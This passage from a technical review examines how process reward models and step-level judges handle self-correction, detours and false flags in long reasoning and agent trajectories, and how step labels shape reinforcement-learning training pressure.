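| MATH500 | 5.7 | 5,376 | +6.0 | +3.8 |
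| OlympiadBench | 8.3 | 8,150 | +7.1 | +5.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 12,908 | +8.0 | 0.0 |

The reported advantage is relative to the average of the other five PRMs. Relative to the best of them, the advantage grows across the benchmarks up to OlympiadBench, then disappears on AIME 2024. Length and difficulty increase along with reflection, so the trend can't show which of the three the PRM handles better.

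### Thinking traces and final responses

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 usually produces a long thinking trace and then a short, orderly response. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that developers have trained most PRMs on text like the final response. To test what happens when such PRMs choose training data from thinking traces, they had four PRMs score 59,000 outputs of Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. They split each trace into steps at blank lines, averaged the step scores and kept each PRM's top 1,000 traces. They then fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model on each selection and compared the results with those from random and human-curated sets of the same size. GPQA-Diamond, the last test in the table, consists of 198 PhD-level science questions.

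| Who chose the 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Same 72B PRM, scoring final responses | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
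| Human curators | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

Math-Shepherd's selection was worse than a random one on all four tests. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM matched the human curators on AIME 2024 and fell short of them on the others. It did slightly better when it scored only the final responses. Zou and colleagues conclude that PRMs are more used to final responses than to thinking. The difference is in the direction they expected but amounts to one problem on AIME 2024, four on MATH500 and three on GPQA-Diamond.

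They also compared the scores that the 72B PRM gave to 1,000 outputs each from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily for thinking traces and separated more clearly for final responses. That separation is between the two models' responses, and it does not show that the PRM can distinguish good reasoning from bad.

Nobody labelled individual steps in this study, so self-correction is only one possible reason for the poor selections. Zou and colleagues mention branching (revisiting earlier steps and trying alternatives), repetition and loose connections between steps. Ranking examples by average PRM score also does not select for variety or difficulty, which a human curator might want.

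### ReasonFlux-PRM's own reward

Zou and colleagues responded with a PRM trained on thinking traces. Its training target for each step combines three scores. Let *x* be the problem, *sₜ* step *t* of the thinking, *a* the final response, and *aₜ* step *t* of that response. Φ turns text into a vector, and sim measures how similar two vectors are.

- Alignment: *r*(align) = sim(Φ(*sₜ*), Φ(*aₜ*))
- Quality: *r*(qual) = *J*(*sₜ* | *x*, *s*₁…*sₜ*₋₁, *a*), where *J* is a strong language model such as GPT-4o that judges whether the step is sound
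- Coherence: *r*(coh) = log [ exp(sim(Φ(*sₜ*₋₁), Φ(*sₜ*))/τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(Φ(*sₜ*₋₁), Φ(*s′*))/τ) ], where the sum runs over steps *s′* from unrelated traces and τ is a constant

Alignment is high when a thinking step resembles the matching step of the final response. Final responses usually leave out dead ends, so a sensible attempt that the model later dropped tends to score low. A recovered mistake may score higher, because this kind of similarity mostly reflects the topic, and "17 × 4 = 58" looks very much like "17 × 4 = 68". The formula also pairs steps by number, which assumes that both texts have the same number of steps. If a model spends five steps on a dead end, every later thinking step is compared with the wrong part of the response.

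Coherence is high when a step resembles the one just before it. Its stated purpose is to penalize "incoherent transitions or topic shifts". Switching methods is a topic shift, and so is returning to a much earlier point. A small repair such as "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68" would lower the score less because it stays on the same subject.

The quality score is there partly to protect useful steps that don't resemble the response. The way the three scores combine helps as well:

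*r*(step) = Σₖ *wₖ* · *rₖ*, with *wₖ* = exp(*rₖ*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*rⱼ*)

The highest of a step's three scores (quality, alignment and coherence) gets the most weight, which reduces the penalty for exploring but doesn't remove it. In an invented example, two steps are equally sound, each with a quality score of 0.9. The first is on the main line of argument and scores 0.8 for alignment and 0.5 for coherence. The second starts a branch that the model later abandons, and scores 0.3 for alignment and −1 for coherence. The first step gets 0.76 overall and the second gets 0.54.

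A separate score covers the whole trace. A language model summarizes the strategy behind the trace as a template, and another model tries several times to solve the problem by following that template. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, so a dead end doesn't lower it if the template leaves the dead end out.

The new PRM selected good training data. Fine-tuning on its top 1,000 examples gave 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025, 84.8% on MATH500 and 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond, equal to or better than human curation on every test. The comparison with the other PRMs may not be fair, because Zou and colleagues trace the examples to the same 59,000 Gemini outputs in one passage and to OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of DeepSeek-R1 outputs, in another. They also never test the PRM without the alignment or coherence score, so although the formula implies a penalty on abandoned branches,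 the size of that penalty has not been measured.

### Possible causes

The most obvious explanation for these results is that PRMs were trained on too little self-correction. The experiment with cut-off labels gives this some support. Even with labels only up to the first error, a PRM trained on long solutions chose the right answer from 64 candidates for 78.0% of MATH500 problems. The PRMs that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on public datasets of shorter solutions reached 71.2% and 75.8%. Training on long reasoning may therefore help even when the labels never cover a repair. However, the labelers also differed, and o1's more accurate labels could account for part of the gain.

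How the text is split into steps seems to matter less, at least for ranking. Yang and colleagues took solutions by a small DeepSeek model to AIME 2024 and split them either at blank lines or at words that signal reflection. Each PRM chose among ten candidates per problem, of which at most two were right. Changing the split changed each PRM's result by at most one problem. The new PRM solved 15 or 16 of the 30 problems, and no other PRM solved more than 11. The choice of split could still distort the scores of single steps. The new PRM's training data has longer steps than the public datasets, so the older PRMs were also judging steps of a length they weren't trained on.

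Averaging step scores can turn small deductions for exploration into a large disadvantage. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to ordinary steps and 0.5 to exploratory ones. A 100-step trace with 30 exploratory steps averages 0.815, compared with 0.95 for a trace that goes straight to the answer. When a developer keeps fewer than 2% of the traces, as Zou and colleagues did, that difference could exclude almost every trace with much exploration. Averaging can't explain the rejections that Yang and colleagues found if they used the last step's score alone.

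The choice of cutoff may also affect how a PRM appears to perform, and DeltaBench gives the clearest sign of this. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, built from 1,236 long chains of thought in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Human annotators marked every section that contained an error, including errors after the first. For PRMs, a section counted as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. By that measure, Skywork's 7B PRM detected almost no errors, with an F1 of 2.2%. Yet within a single solution, the section it scored lowest contained an error 32% of the time. The same PRM rejected most of the correct steps in the test by Yang and colleagues, so whether it looks harsh or lenient depends heavily on the cutoff.

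### Later tests

No judge did well on DeltaBench. The best language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 of 40.8%, and the best PRM, Qwen's 7B model, reached 29.2%. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 37%, so most of the sections it flagged had no error. Reasoning models such as o1-preview were no better than ordinary ones. Language-model judges got worse as the reasoning got longer, while PRMs did about equally poorly at all lengths. He et al. also labelled reflections and found about 68% of them useless, but they don't report whether judges flagged reflective sections more often than others.

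These models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of mistake-free and repaired solutions on newer judges. The closest recent evidence is *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges with and without access to later steps. Without them, the judge found the first error in 49.2% of cases, pointed to the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, it pointed to the wrong step in only 15.7% of cases. Zhang and colleagues say this is largely because the judge stopped mistaking useful detours for errors. If they are right, judges that read only the prefix still have the problem in late 2026, and access to later steps removes a good part of it.

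The overall rates aren't enough to support that explanation, since a judge can misplace an error for other reasons. On *ProcessBench*, where solutions are short, reading later steps shows no clear benefit. The 4-billion-parameter GPRM, which reads them, has an F1 of 74.3%, the same as the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM, which doesn't. GPRM can guide a search only if the model first extends every candidate step into a full solution.

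GPRM also takes its own verdicts on earlier steps as input. Zhang and colleagues found that this makes its judgments more consistent, but a wrong verdict could then spread to later steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) documents such a failure in an error detector that carries errors forward. In one case, the detector marked one statement as false because it had retrieved a related but different claim, then flagged 18 steps in a row. Errors of this kind made up 44.48% of its false alarms.

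Other recent work leaves out self-correction. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tests its method only on reasoning without reflection or backtracking. It sketches an extension in which the judge would score a graph of the claims the model currently relies on, and a correction would delete or change a claim. In the arithmetic example, removing the 58 and the sum built on it would make the graph free of errors again. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tests judges only on finding the first error in solutions to logic and science problems. It finds that PRMs tend to overlook errors and that language-model judges tend to report errors too early, so the two kinds of judge would probably fail on repaired work in different ways.

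How much this matters depends on how many errors in long reasoning are harmless. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps depend on which in 1,260 traces from five models. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A judge that rejects every trace with an error would therefore reject a lot of good reasoning. The 79.6% may be too high, because a language model drew the connections and any link it missed makes an error look unused. The figure also includes branches the model dropped without noticing the mistake, so it overstates how often models repair their errors.

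Lee and colleagues also counted checks made in the middle of a solution, which the study by Kang and colleagues left out. These occurred 19.1 times per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, a judge rated 64% of the original statements and 84% of the replacements as right. The corrections helped overall, but many of the replaced statements had already been right. The traces also contained 161 proofs by contradiction, in which the model deliberately assumes something false in order to refute it. A step-level judge could easily mark such an assumption as a mistake.

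Backtracking can also be a sign of trouble. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 attempts at AIME problems by Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Early, isolated repairs were often compatible with a right answer. In wrong attempts, the model more often backtracked repeatedly and late. A judge that estimates the chance of success would have good reason to lower its score during repeated, late backtracking, even if every line were true.

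## Evidence from agent trajectories

In two 2026 benchmarks with a human label on every step, judges of agents seem to approve wrong steps more often than they flag correct ones. In this they don't look much like the harsh mathematics PRMs that Yang and colleagues tested. Neither benchmark counts how many of the correct steps that judges flagged were detours or repairs.

### Wrong steps in successful runs

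Fan and colleagues built *AgentProcessBench* from 1,000 trajectories, with five models each attempting the same 200 tasks. Two trained people labelled each trajectory separately. They gave the same label to 89.1% of the 8,509 steps and settled the rest by discussion. Both could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have swayed them in the same direction. When a different group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

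| Source of tasks | Steps per successful run | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs | Right steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several lookups) | 2.7 | 14.0% | 64.6% | 25.5% |
| GAIA (web research) | 4.0 | 12.4% | 62.6% | 27.1% |
| BFCL (series of tool calls) | 11.5 | 3.8% | 31.9% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 12.6 | 8.0% | 48.0% | 47.3% |

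Between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs are wrong. In customer service, this is about one wrong step per successful run. The wrong steps are probably concentrated in fewer runs than this average suggests, because under error propagation one mistake can make several steps wrong. Some wrong steps are also not recovered mistakes, since a step that breaks a company policy gets −1 even if the agent never corrects it and still completes the task.

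Labeling every step with the run's outcome would approve the wrong steps in successful runs and reject the right steps in failed ones, which on BFCL are almost two-thirds of the total.

Qwen3-4B solved the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to stop early on hard tasks, before making more errors. An average over steps can therefore favor an agent that gives up over one that recovers. Suppose two agents each take three correct steps and then search for the wrong company. The first stops there and fails the task, with three of its four steps correct. The second reads six pages about the wrong company, notices the mistake, and finishes the task in five correct steps. Under error propagation, only 8 of its 15 steps are correct, so it scores 53% against the first agent's 75%.

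### Judges that approve too much

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to read each complete trajectory and label every step as good (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1). Google's Gemini 3 Flash with extended thinking did best, matching the human label on 81.6% of steps. Based on the mix of labels in the data, a judge that gave every step +1 would match about 63%. Eight of the 20 judges, all Qwen or Llama models, scored below that.

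Judges had more trouble finding the first mistake. The best judge located it, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of trajectories. On the longest quarter of trajectories, accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge, while accuracy over all steps fell by 4 to 13 points.

Fan and colleagues closely examined the errors of two judges, a Gemini 3 Flash model and Qwen3-30B. Both gave +1 too often, and Qwen did so more than Gemini. Neutral steps, which include reasonable exploration, were the hardest for them to label, and they mostly mistook these steps for good ones rather than errors. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a search's usefulness often becomes clear only when a later step uses what it found.

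This finding is some evidence against the common complaint that step-level judges penalize exploration. If the two judges are typical, an agent loses no points for a dead link or a fruitless search and may even gain some.

These 20 judges may not be typical. The prompt told them to rely on what the agent knew at the time and to give 0 to reasonable attempts that failed for outside reasons. A judge with less nuanced instructions could be harsher. All 20 were general language models, whereas the judges that rejected so many repaired mathematics solutions were trained PRMs. None of the 20 is among the leading models of late 2026.

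The results don't separate corrections from ordinary good steps, because both get +1. The judges' instructions were slightly less generous to corrections than the human labelers' were. The judges' prompt leaves corrections out of its definition of +1 and mentions them only as a reason to stop giving −1 to the steps that follow a mistake, so a judge that read it literally might give a correction 0.

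Leniency is a poor way to protect repaired work, because a judge that overlooks recovered mistakes will tend to overlook unrecovered ones too. Fan and colleagues list five common kinds of judging error. In three of them, the judge misses a false statement, a flaw in the reasoning (such as repeating a failed action unchanged), or a bad tool call. In the fourth, the judge is too strict and fails a good step for breaking a constraint that the judge invented. In the fifth, the judge confuses acceptable exploration with waste.

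Fan and colleagues trained a judge with GRPO on the human labels for 800 of the trajectories, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. They don't say whether they kept the five attempts at each task together when they split the data, so part of the gain could come from the judge having seen other attempts at the same tasks during training.

### Dropping error propagation

Fan and colleagues also tested whether error propagation makes step labels more useful for choosing between attempts. They took eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA tasks. An evaluator kept the attempts it believed had succeeded, then used its step labels to choose one. The original version applied error propagation, while in the independent version the evaluator judged each step without carrying earlier errors forward. The table shows how often the chosen attempt was right, along with the result of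 taking the first attempt the evaluator believed had succeeded.

| Evaluator | No step labels | Step labels with propagation | Independent step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Judging independently helped the first evaluator, DeepSeek-V3.2, but hurt the two stronger ones, its thinking version and Gemini, which did worse than with no step labels at all. The test probably had only 53 tasks, since every percentage in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 53. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained two tasks, its thinking version lost seven, and Gemini lost three. A difference of two or three tasks could easily be chance, but seven is harder to dismiss.

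It makes sense that propagation would help here. An agent that opens the wrong company's annual report and then reads it carefully takes one wrong step and many that look competent. If each step is judged independently, this attempt scores almost as well as a correct one, whereas with propagation most of its steps count as wrong.

The rule can also cause errors by spreading a false flag to later steps. Fan and colleagues suggest that propagation helps when the evaluator can reliably identify chains of errors, but their accuracy figures don't clearly support this. On GAIA, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched 61.8% of the human step labels and its thinking version matched 60.2%, yet dropping the rule moved their results in opposite directions. Evaluators must also give the verdict on the whole attempt in response to the same published prompt, so changing the rule may have changed which attempts passed the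 first stage.

"Independent" here means without propagation. Fan and colleagues don't say that the evaluator was given any less of the trajectory, so the experiment doesn't test a judge that reads one step at a time. It gives some evidence for marking down steps that rest on an uncorrected mistake, like step 3 of the arithmetic example, but none for marking down repairs, which can earn credit in both versions.

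### False flags in computer use

CUAStepBench, the benchmark by Wan and colleagues, is better suited to finding steps that judges wrongly flag as errors, because its human labelers count harmless detours as correct. It covers 278 runs in 177 applications, and about 500 of its 5,634 steps are errors.

Wan and colleagues tested their own system, SeekJudge, with three sets of underlying models. They also tested two other judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. These normally judge only whole runs, so they used SeekJudge's prompt to label steps. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the other two columns and the approximate number of errors.

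| Judge | Flagged steps that were errors | Errors that the judge flagged | Correct steps flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 4% |
| SeekJudge-9B, trained for the task | 44.5% | 33.1% | 4% |
| SeekJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 20.4% | 3% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 3% |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 1% |
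| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 7% |

For five of the six judges, at least half of the flagged steps were not errors by the human standard. All six missed most of the real errors.

The share of correct flags is low partly because correct steps outnumber errors by about ten to one. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 4% of correct steps produces as many false flags as true ones. The harm from these false flags depends on how a developer uses them. A 4% rate hardly affects an average over steps, but if false flags fell at random, a rule that rejected any run with a flagged step would reject more than half of all flawless 20-step runs.

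Wan and colleagues don't break down the false flags, so it's unknown how many were on detours or recoveries. Their scoring partly protects detours, because SeekJudge's step prompt sorts steps into nine classes and only three count as errors: a wrong action with consequences, a pointless repeat, and a false claim to have finished. A step the judge recognizes as a detour counts as correct, so a detour is falsely flagged only if the judge mistakes it for one of those three errors.

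One of the three classes, the pointless repeat, does not fit the human standard well. It is an action whose result the agent has already seen and that no later step needs. Clicking the same tab twice would qualify, but the human labelers would pass the second click because it does no harm. Some false flags may therefore come from translating between the two schemes rather than from the judge misreading the step.

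Other judging errors seem to come from missing evidence. With the two large models, Wan and colleagues compared a version of SeekJudge that works only from text summaries of each step with one that can also query particular screenshots. Access to the screenshots raised F1 on step errors from 38.7% to 45.7%.

The benchmark is also deliberately hard. Wan and colleagues kept runs for which an early version of their system found no clear evidence of either success or failure, so judges should do better on ordinary runs. A human expert who judged whole runs without seeing the labels was right 80.9% of the time. There is no such figure for individual steps, so it's hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from judges' errors.

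### Clean runs and real ones

A direct way to measure a judge's false alarms is to give it correct runs. *trajectory-judge* does this with a simulated customer-support desk. A script produces 100 correct runs, and a program makes 300 faulty ones, each by inserting a single fault into a correct run, such as a refund without the required eligibility check.

| Judge | Correct runs flagged | Faulty runs flagged |
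|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, checks each step | 0 of 100 | 86% |
| Same model, sees only the request and final reply | 33 of 100 | 61% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks each step | 100 of 100 | 99% |

The 14B model caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms when it checked each step than when it judged only the reply. The 8B model, given the same step-checking instructions, flagged nearly everything. It would score very well on a test made up only of faulty runs, so *trajectory-judge* compares a judge's verdict on each faulty run with its verdict on the correct run that the faulty one came from.

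A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of its flags would be wrong.

The bigger limitation is that the correct runs are too tidy. Each follows the same six-step procedure, with no dead ends, repeated calls or repaired mistakes. This can be misleading. A simple rule that requires certain tool calls in a set order flagged none of the 100 scripted runs. But when a real model worked through 60 cases at the same support desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the study's main rule checker had passed.

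The 14B model did much better than this rule on the same 47 runs. It flagged 4 when it checked each step and 18 when it saw only the request and reply. All 4 runs flagged by the step check contained a repeated call. These calls could be harmless redundancy that a strict judge might punish, or they could be real faults. One of the inserted fault types is looking up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, and the main checker can't detect it. The model was also judging runs it had produced itself. Four in 47 is still the closest these studies come to a false-alarm rate on unscripted agent runs, but the sample is very small.

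### What recovery studies add

Two 2026 studies of computer-use agents rely on step-level judges to find mistakes, but neither reports how often those judges raise false alarms.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, used two judges to select training data. One checks whether an action is a sensible next move, given the history and the current screen. The other checks whether the action worked by comparing the screens before and after it. On 200 sampled steps, the judges agreed with human experts 88.7% and 90.6% of the time. Both rates are higher than any judge's on *AgentProcessBench*, but the two judges here answer narrower yes-or-no questions. The rates also don't show whether the errors were false alarms or misses.

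In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge check for errors after each step while the agent was still running. If the judge found one, the agent had to return to an earlier state before continuing, so a false alarm would interrupt a run that was going well. Task success rose slightly for two agents, from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell for two others, from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. Bang and colleagues attribute the losses to these two agents' difficulty returning to the earlier state. False alarms could also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two causes. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the variation between runs is about as large as the changes.

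In another experiment, they retried tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed. Resuming from just before the detected error worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had few retries. But resuming from a randomly chosen earlier step also beat starting over, so the benefit doesn't depend on the detector finding the exact mistake.

Judging whether a recovery worked is also difficult. Bang and colleagues use an automatic test that compares the restored screen with the original one, then replays the rest of the original actions to see whether the task still succeeds. In 50 cases where this test and GPT-5.4 disagreed about a recovery, human annotators sided with the test 54% of the time and with GPT-5.4 the rest. These were only the disputed cases, so GPT-5.4's overall accuracy could be much higher. The task was hard for people too, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 82% of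 the time across this and two similar comparisons.

The two studies also suggest that agents often repair mistakes without undoing them. After an induced mistake, and with no instruction to go back, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state within two steps 27.0% of the time, and EvoCUA-32B 0.9% of the time. When Claude had up to ten steps, its rate fell to 6.4%, perhaps because it was continuing with the task by then. The automatic test doesn't count mistakes fixed another way. Bu and colleagues instead measured whether agents finished the task. They had agents take over runs in which an earlier agent had made a real mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of the tasks when the earlier agent had taken one more step after the mistake, and 33.5% when it had taken five.

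The agents and tasks differ, so the two sets of rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, an agent that has typed the wrong font size may type the right one over it without pressing undo. Wan and colleagues class a step as a correction only if it explicitly reverses an earlier error. A judge that applied this definition strictly could treat overtyping as an ordinary step, neither penalizing it nor recognizing it as a correction.

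## How step scores become training pressure

When a developer trains on step scores, every label pushes the model toward some behavior or away from it. The simplest method adds the average step label to the outcome reward:

*R* = outcome + *w* × (average step label)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each label is +1 or −1, and the weight *w* sets how much the labels count. Wan and colleagues reward computer-use agents this way, but use a graded score for the whole run instead of the 0-or-1 outcome. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar formula for mathematics, credited to Zou and colleagues: λ × (average PRM score) + (1 − λ) × outcome.

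Developers add step labels because an outcome reward gives all failed rollouts the same score. In a sample of 3,000 failed rollouts, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

### Four rollouts of one problem

Suppose training samples four rollouts for the problem 17 × 24 + 15, with *w* = 1. Rollout A solves it in six correct steps. Rollout B is the six-step example, with the slip in step 2 and the repair in step 4. Rollout C makes the same slip, gets 413, confirms it twice and stops after six steps. Rollout D takes two correct steps and then gives a wrong answer.

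The table compares the harsher first-error rule, which counts every step after the slip as wrong, with error propagation and cessation.

| Rollout | Reward, first-error | Advantage | Reward, propagation and cessation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean | 2.00 | +1.57 | 2.00 | +1.24 |
| B: repaired | 0.33 | −0.17 | 1.33 | +0.58 |
| C: unrepaired | −0.67 | −1.22 | −0.67 | −1.40 |
| D: short failure | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
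| Group average | 0.50 | | 0.75 | |

Under the first-error rule, B has one right label and five wrong ones. Its reward is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33, the same as D's, although B reaches the right answer and D doesn't. This is below the group average, so training makes B less likely. With outcome rewards alone, B would have an advantage of +1. Under propagation and cessation, B has four right labels and two wrong ones, and training reinforces it, though less than it reinforces A.

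The damage comes from the labels on steps 3 to 6, not the label on the slip. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a milder signal: positive on valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. If the labels followed that pattern, B would get 1.00 against a group average of 0.83, so training would still reinforce it.

### How large the weight has to be

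Under the harsher first-error rule, B's reward is 1 − 2*w*/3. The group average is 0.50 for every *w*, because the label terms of these four rollouts happen to cancel, so B drops below the average once *w* exceeds 0.75. At *w* = 1 it ties with D, and at *w* = 2 it scores −0.33 and D scores 0.67. Under propagation and cessation, B's reward is 1 + *w*/3 and the average is 0.5 + *w*/4, so B stays above the average at any weight.

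These thresholds depend on the scale of the labels. PRM scores usually run from 0 to 1, which halves the distance between a right step and a wrong one. In the formula with λ, B falls below the average when λ exceeds 0.6. Wan and colleagues set *w* to 2 but keep every step score between −0.15 and +0.15, so the labels can change a run's reward by at most 0.3. In a mixed group like this one, a term this small would rarely outweigh the difference between success and failure.

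In a group where every answer is right, even a tiny weight *w* matters. In a group with three copies of A and one of B, the outcomes are equal and cancel out, so only the labels distinguish the rollouts. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences. B's advantage is −1.73 for any positive *w*, under both labelling rules. In a group of 16 with one repaired solution, that solution's advantage is −3.87. Repaired solutions therefore face the strongest pressure on problems that the model usually solves cleanly. Liu, Yu and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation in their method, so B's disadvantage in the group of four shrinks in proportion to *w*.

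Some developers replace the average with the lowest step score. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can overemphasize detours. In the four-rollout group, with *w* = 1, using the lowest label gives A a reward of 2, B a reward of 0, and C and D −1 each. B's reward equals the group average of 0, so training neither reinforces nor suppresses B. Both labelling rules give the same rewards here, because one wrong label on step 2 already sets the minimum.

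Adding easy steps can raise an average. If B continued with six true but pointless checks, propagation and cessation would label ten of its twelve steps right, and its average label would rise from 0.33 to 0.67. The model would earn more reward without solving the problem any better.

### One advantage for the whole rollout, or one for each step

So far, all the steps of a rollout have shared one advantage, as in plain GRPO. *PAMT* (2026), which trains a translation model, explains that this is because the whole reward arrives at the last token, so the reward still to come is the same from every point in the rollout. Adding step labels to that final reward changes its size but doesn't tie any part of it to a particular step.

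*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, also describes a version with separate credit for each step. A PRM scores every step of every rollout in the group. The method subtracts the average of all these scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation. A step's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores from that step to the end:

advantage of step *t* = *r̃ₜ* + *r̃ₜ₊₁* + … + *r̃ₙ*

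The next table applies both methods to B, using labels from the same four rollouts. The per-step version leaves out the outcome reward, as the original description does.

| Method and labelling rule | 1: split | 2: slip | 3: 340 + 58 | 4: "Wait" | 5: 340 + 68 | 6: 408 + 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, first-error | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Shared, propagation and cessation | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
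| Per step, first-error | −3.72 | −4.77 | −3.81 | −2.86 | −1.91 | −0.95 |
| Per step, propagation and cessation | +0.59 | −0.20 | +1.08 | +2.35 | +1.57 | +0.78 |

With propagation and cessation labels, per-step credit does roughly what a developer would want. It discourages the slip slightly and reinforces the repair more than any other step. Step 3 also gets a positive advantage, because the good steps after it outweigh its "wrong" label. With first-error labels, per-step credit penalizes the repair more than a shared advantage does, because it adds up the "wrong" labels on steps 4, 5 and 6.

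To see what the model learns to do after a slip, compare its options once it has written 398. It can repair the slip in three steps and get the right answer, or write 398 + 15 = 413 and stop. Adding the remaining labels to the outcome, without normalizing, gives these totals:

| Choice after step 3 | First-error | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and answer 423 | −3 + 1 = −2 | +3 + 1 = +4 |
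| Answer 413 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

These totals leave out the label on step 2 because the model has already made that mistake. Raising the penalty for it from 1 to 10 would discourage the mistake more strongly without discouraging its repair. Penalties on the corrective steps do discourage repair. Under the first-error rule, the model gets three more bad labels if it corrects itself but only one more if it gives the wrong answer, so it scores better by giving the wrong answer.

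*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) more completely separates the score for a mistake from the score for correcting it. The model gathers evidence from a long document by adding and dropping passages. Training compares additions with other additions and drops with other drops. If the model adds a useless passage and later drops it, the addition can get a negative advantage and the drop a positive one.

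A shared advantage harms repairs less than it appears to in the four-rollout example, at least over many updates. B and C both contain the slip, so both are penalized for it. Under the first-error rule, training pushes B down with a strength of 0.17 and C with a strength of 1.22, seven times as much. Among solutions that have already gone wrong, the net effect is to make repair more likely. In general, a penalty that comes before a choice affects all the options equally, so it adds noise to the update but doesn't consistently favor or discourage any of them. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this only approximately true. The noise can also be large when a group is small and contains no rollout like C to compare with B.

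Penalties after the slip don't average out in this way, because they depend on what the model does next. In the four-rollout group, C is as long as B and has just as many steps labeled wrong under the first-error rule, so only the outcome gives the model a reason to repair the slip.

Per-step credit also encourages models to write more steps. With propagation and cessation labels, each extra right step adds 0.78 to the advantage of every step before it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer trajectories or delay the end of a task. Wan and colleagues average their step scores so that a run doesn't earn more just for being long.

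### Charging for failed attempts

An exploratory step can be worth taking even if it usually fails. Suppose a model's usual method solves a certain problem 50% of the time. It could first spend one step testing an alternative. With probability 0.3, the test reveals an approach that succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise the model goes back to its usual method and has lost nothing but the step. Testing the alternative raises the chance of success to

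0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

Now suppose the judge labels the test as wrong whenever it leads nowhere, which happens 70% of the time. If the solution otherwise has nine right steps, the failed test lowers the average label from 1 to 0.8, which reduces the reward by 0.2 when *w* = 1. Setting aside the other labels, the expected reward is 0.62 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.48 with the test and 0.50 without it, so training would discourage the test even though it makes the model considerably more likely to succeed.

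In general, let *p* be the probability that an attempt works, *g* the gain in the chance of success when it does, and *c* the charge when it doesn't. The attempt pays only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

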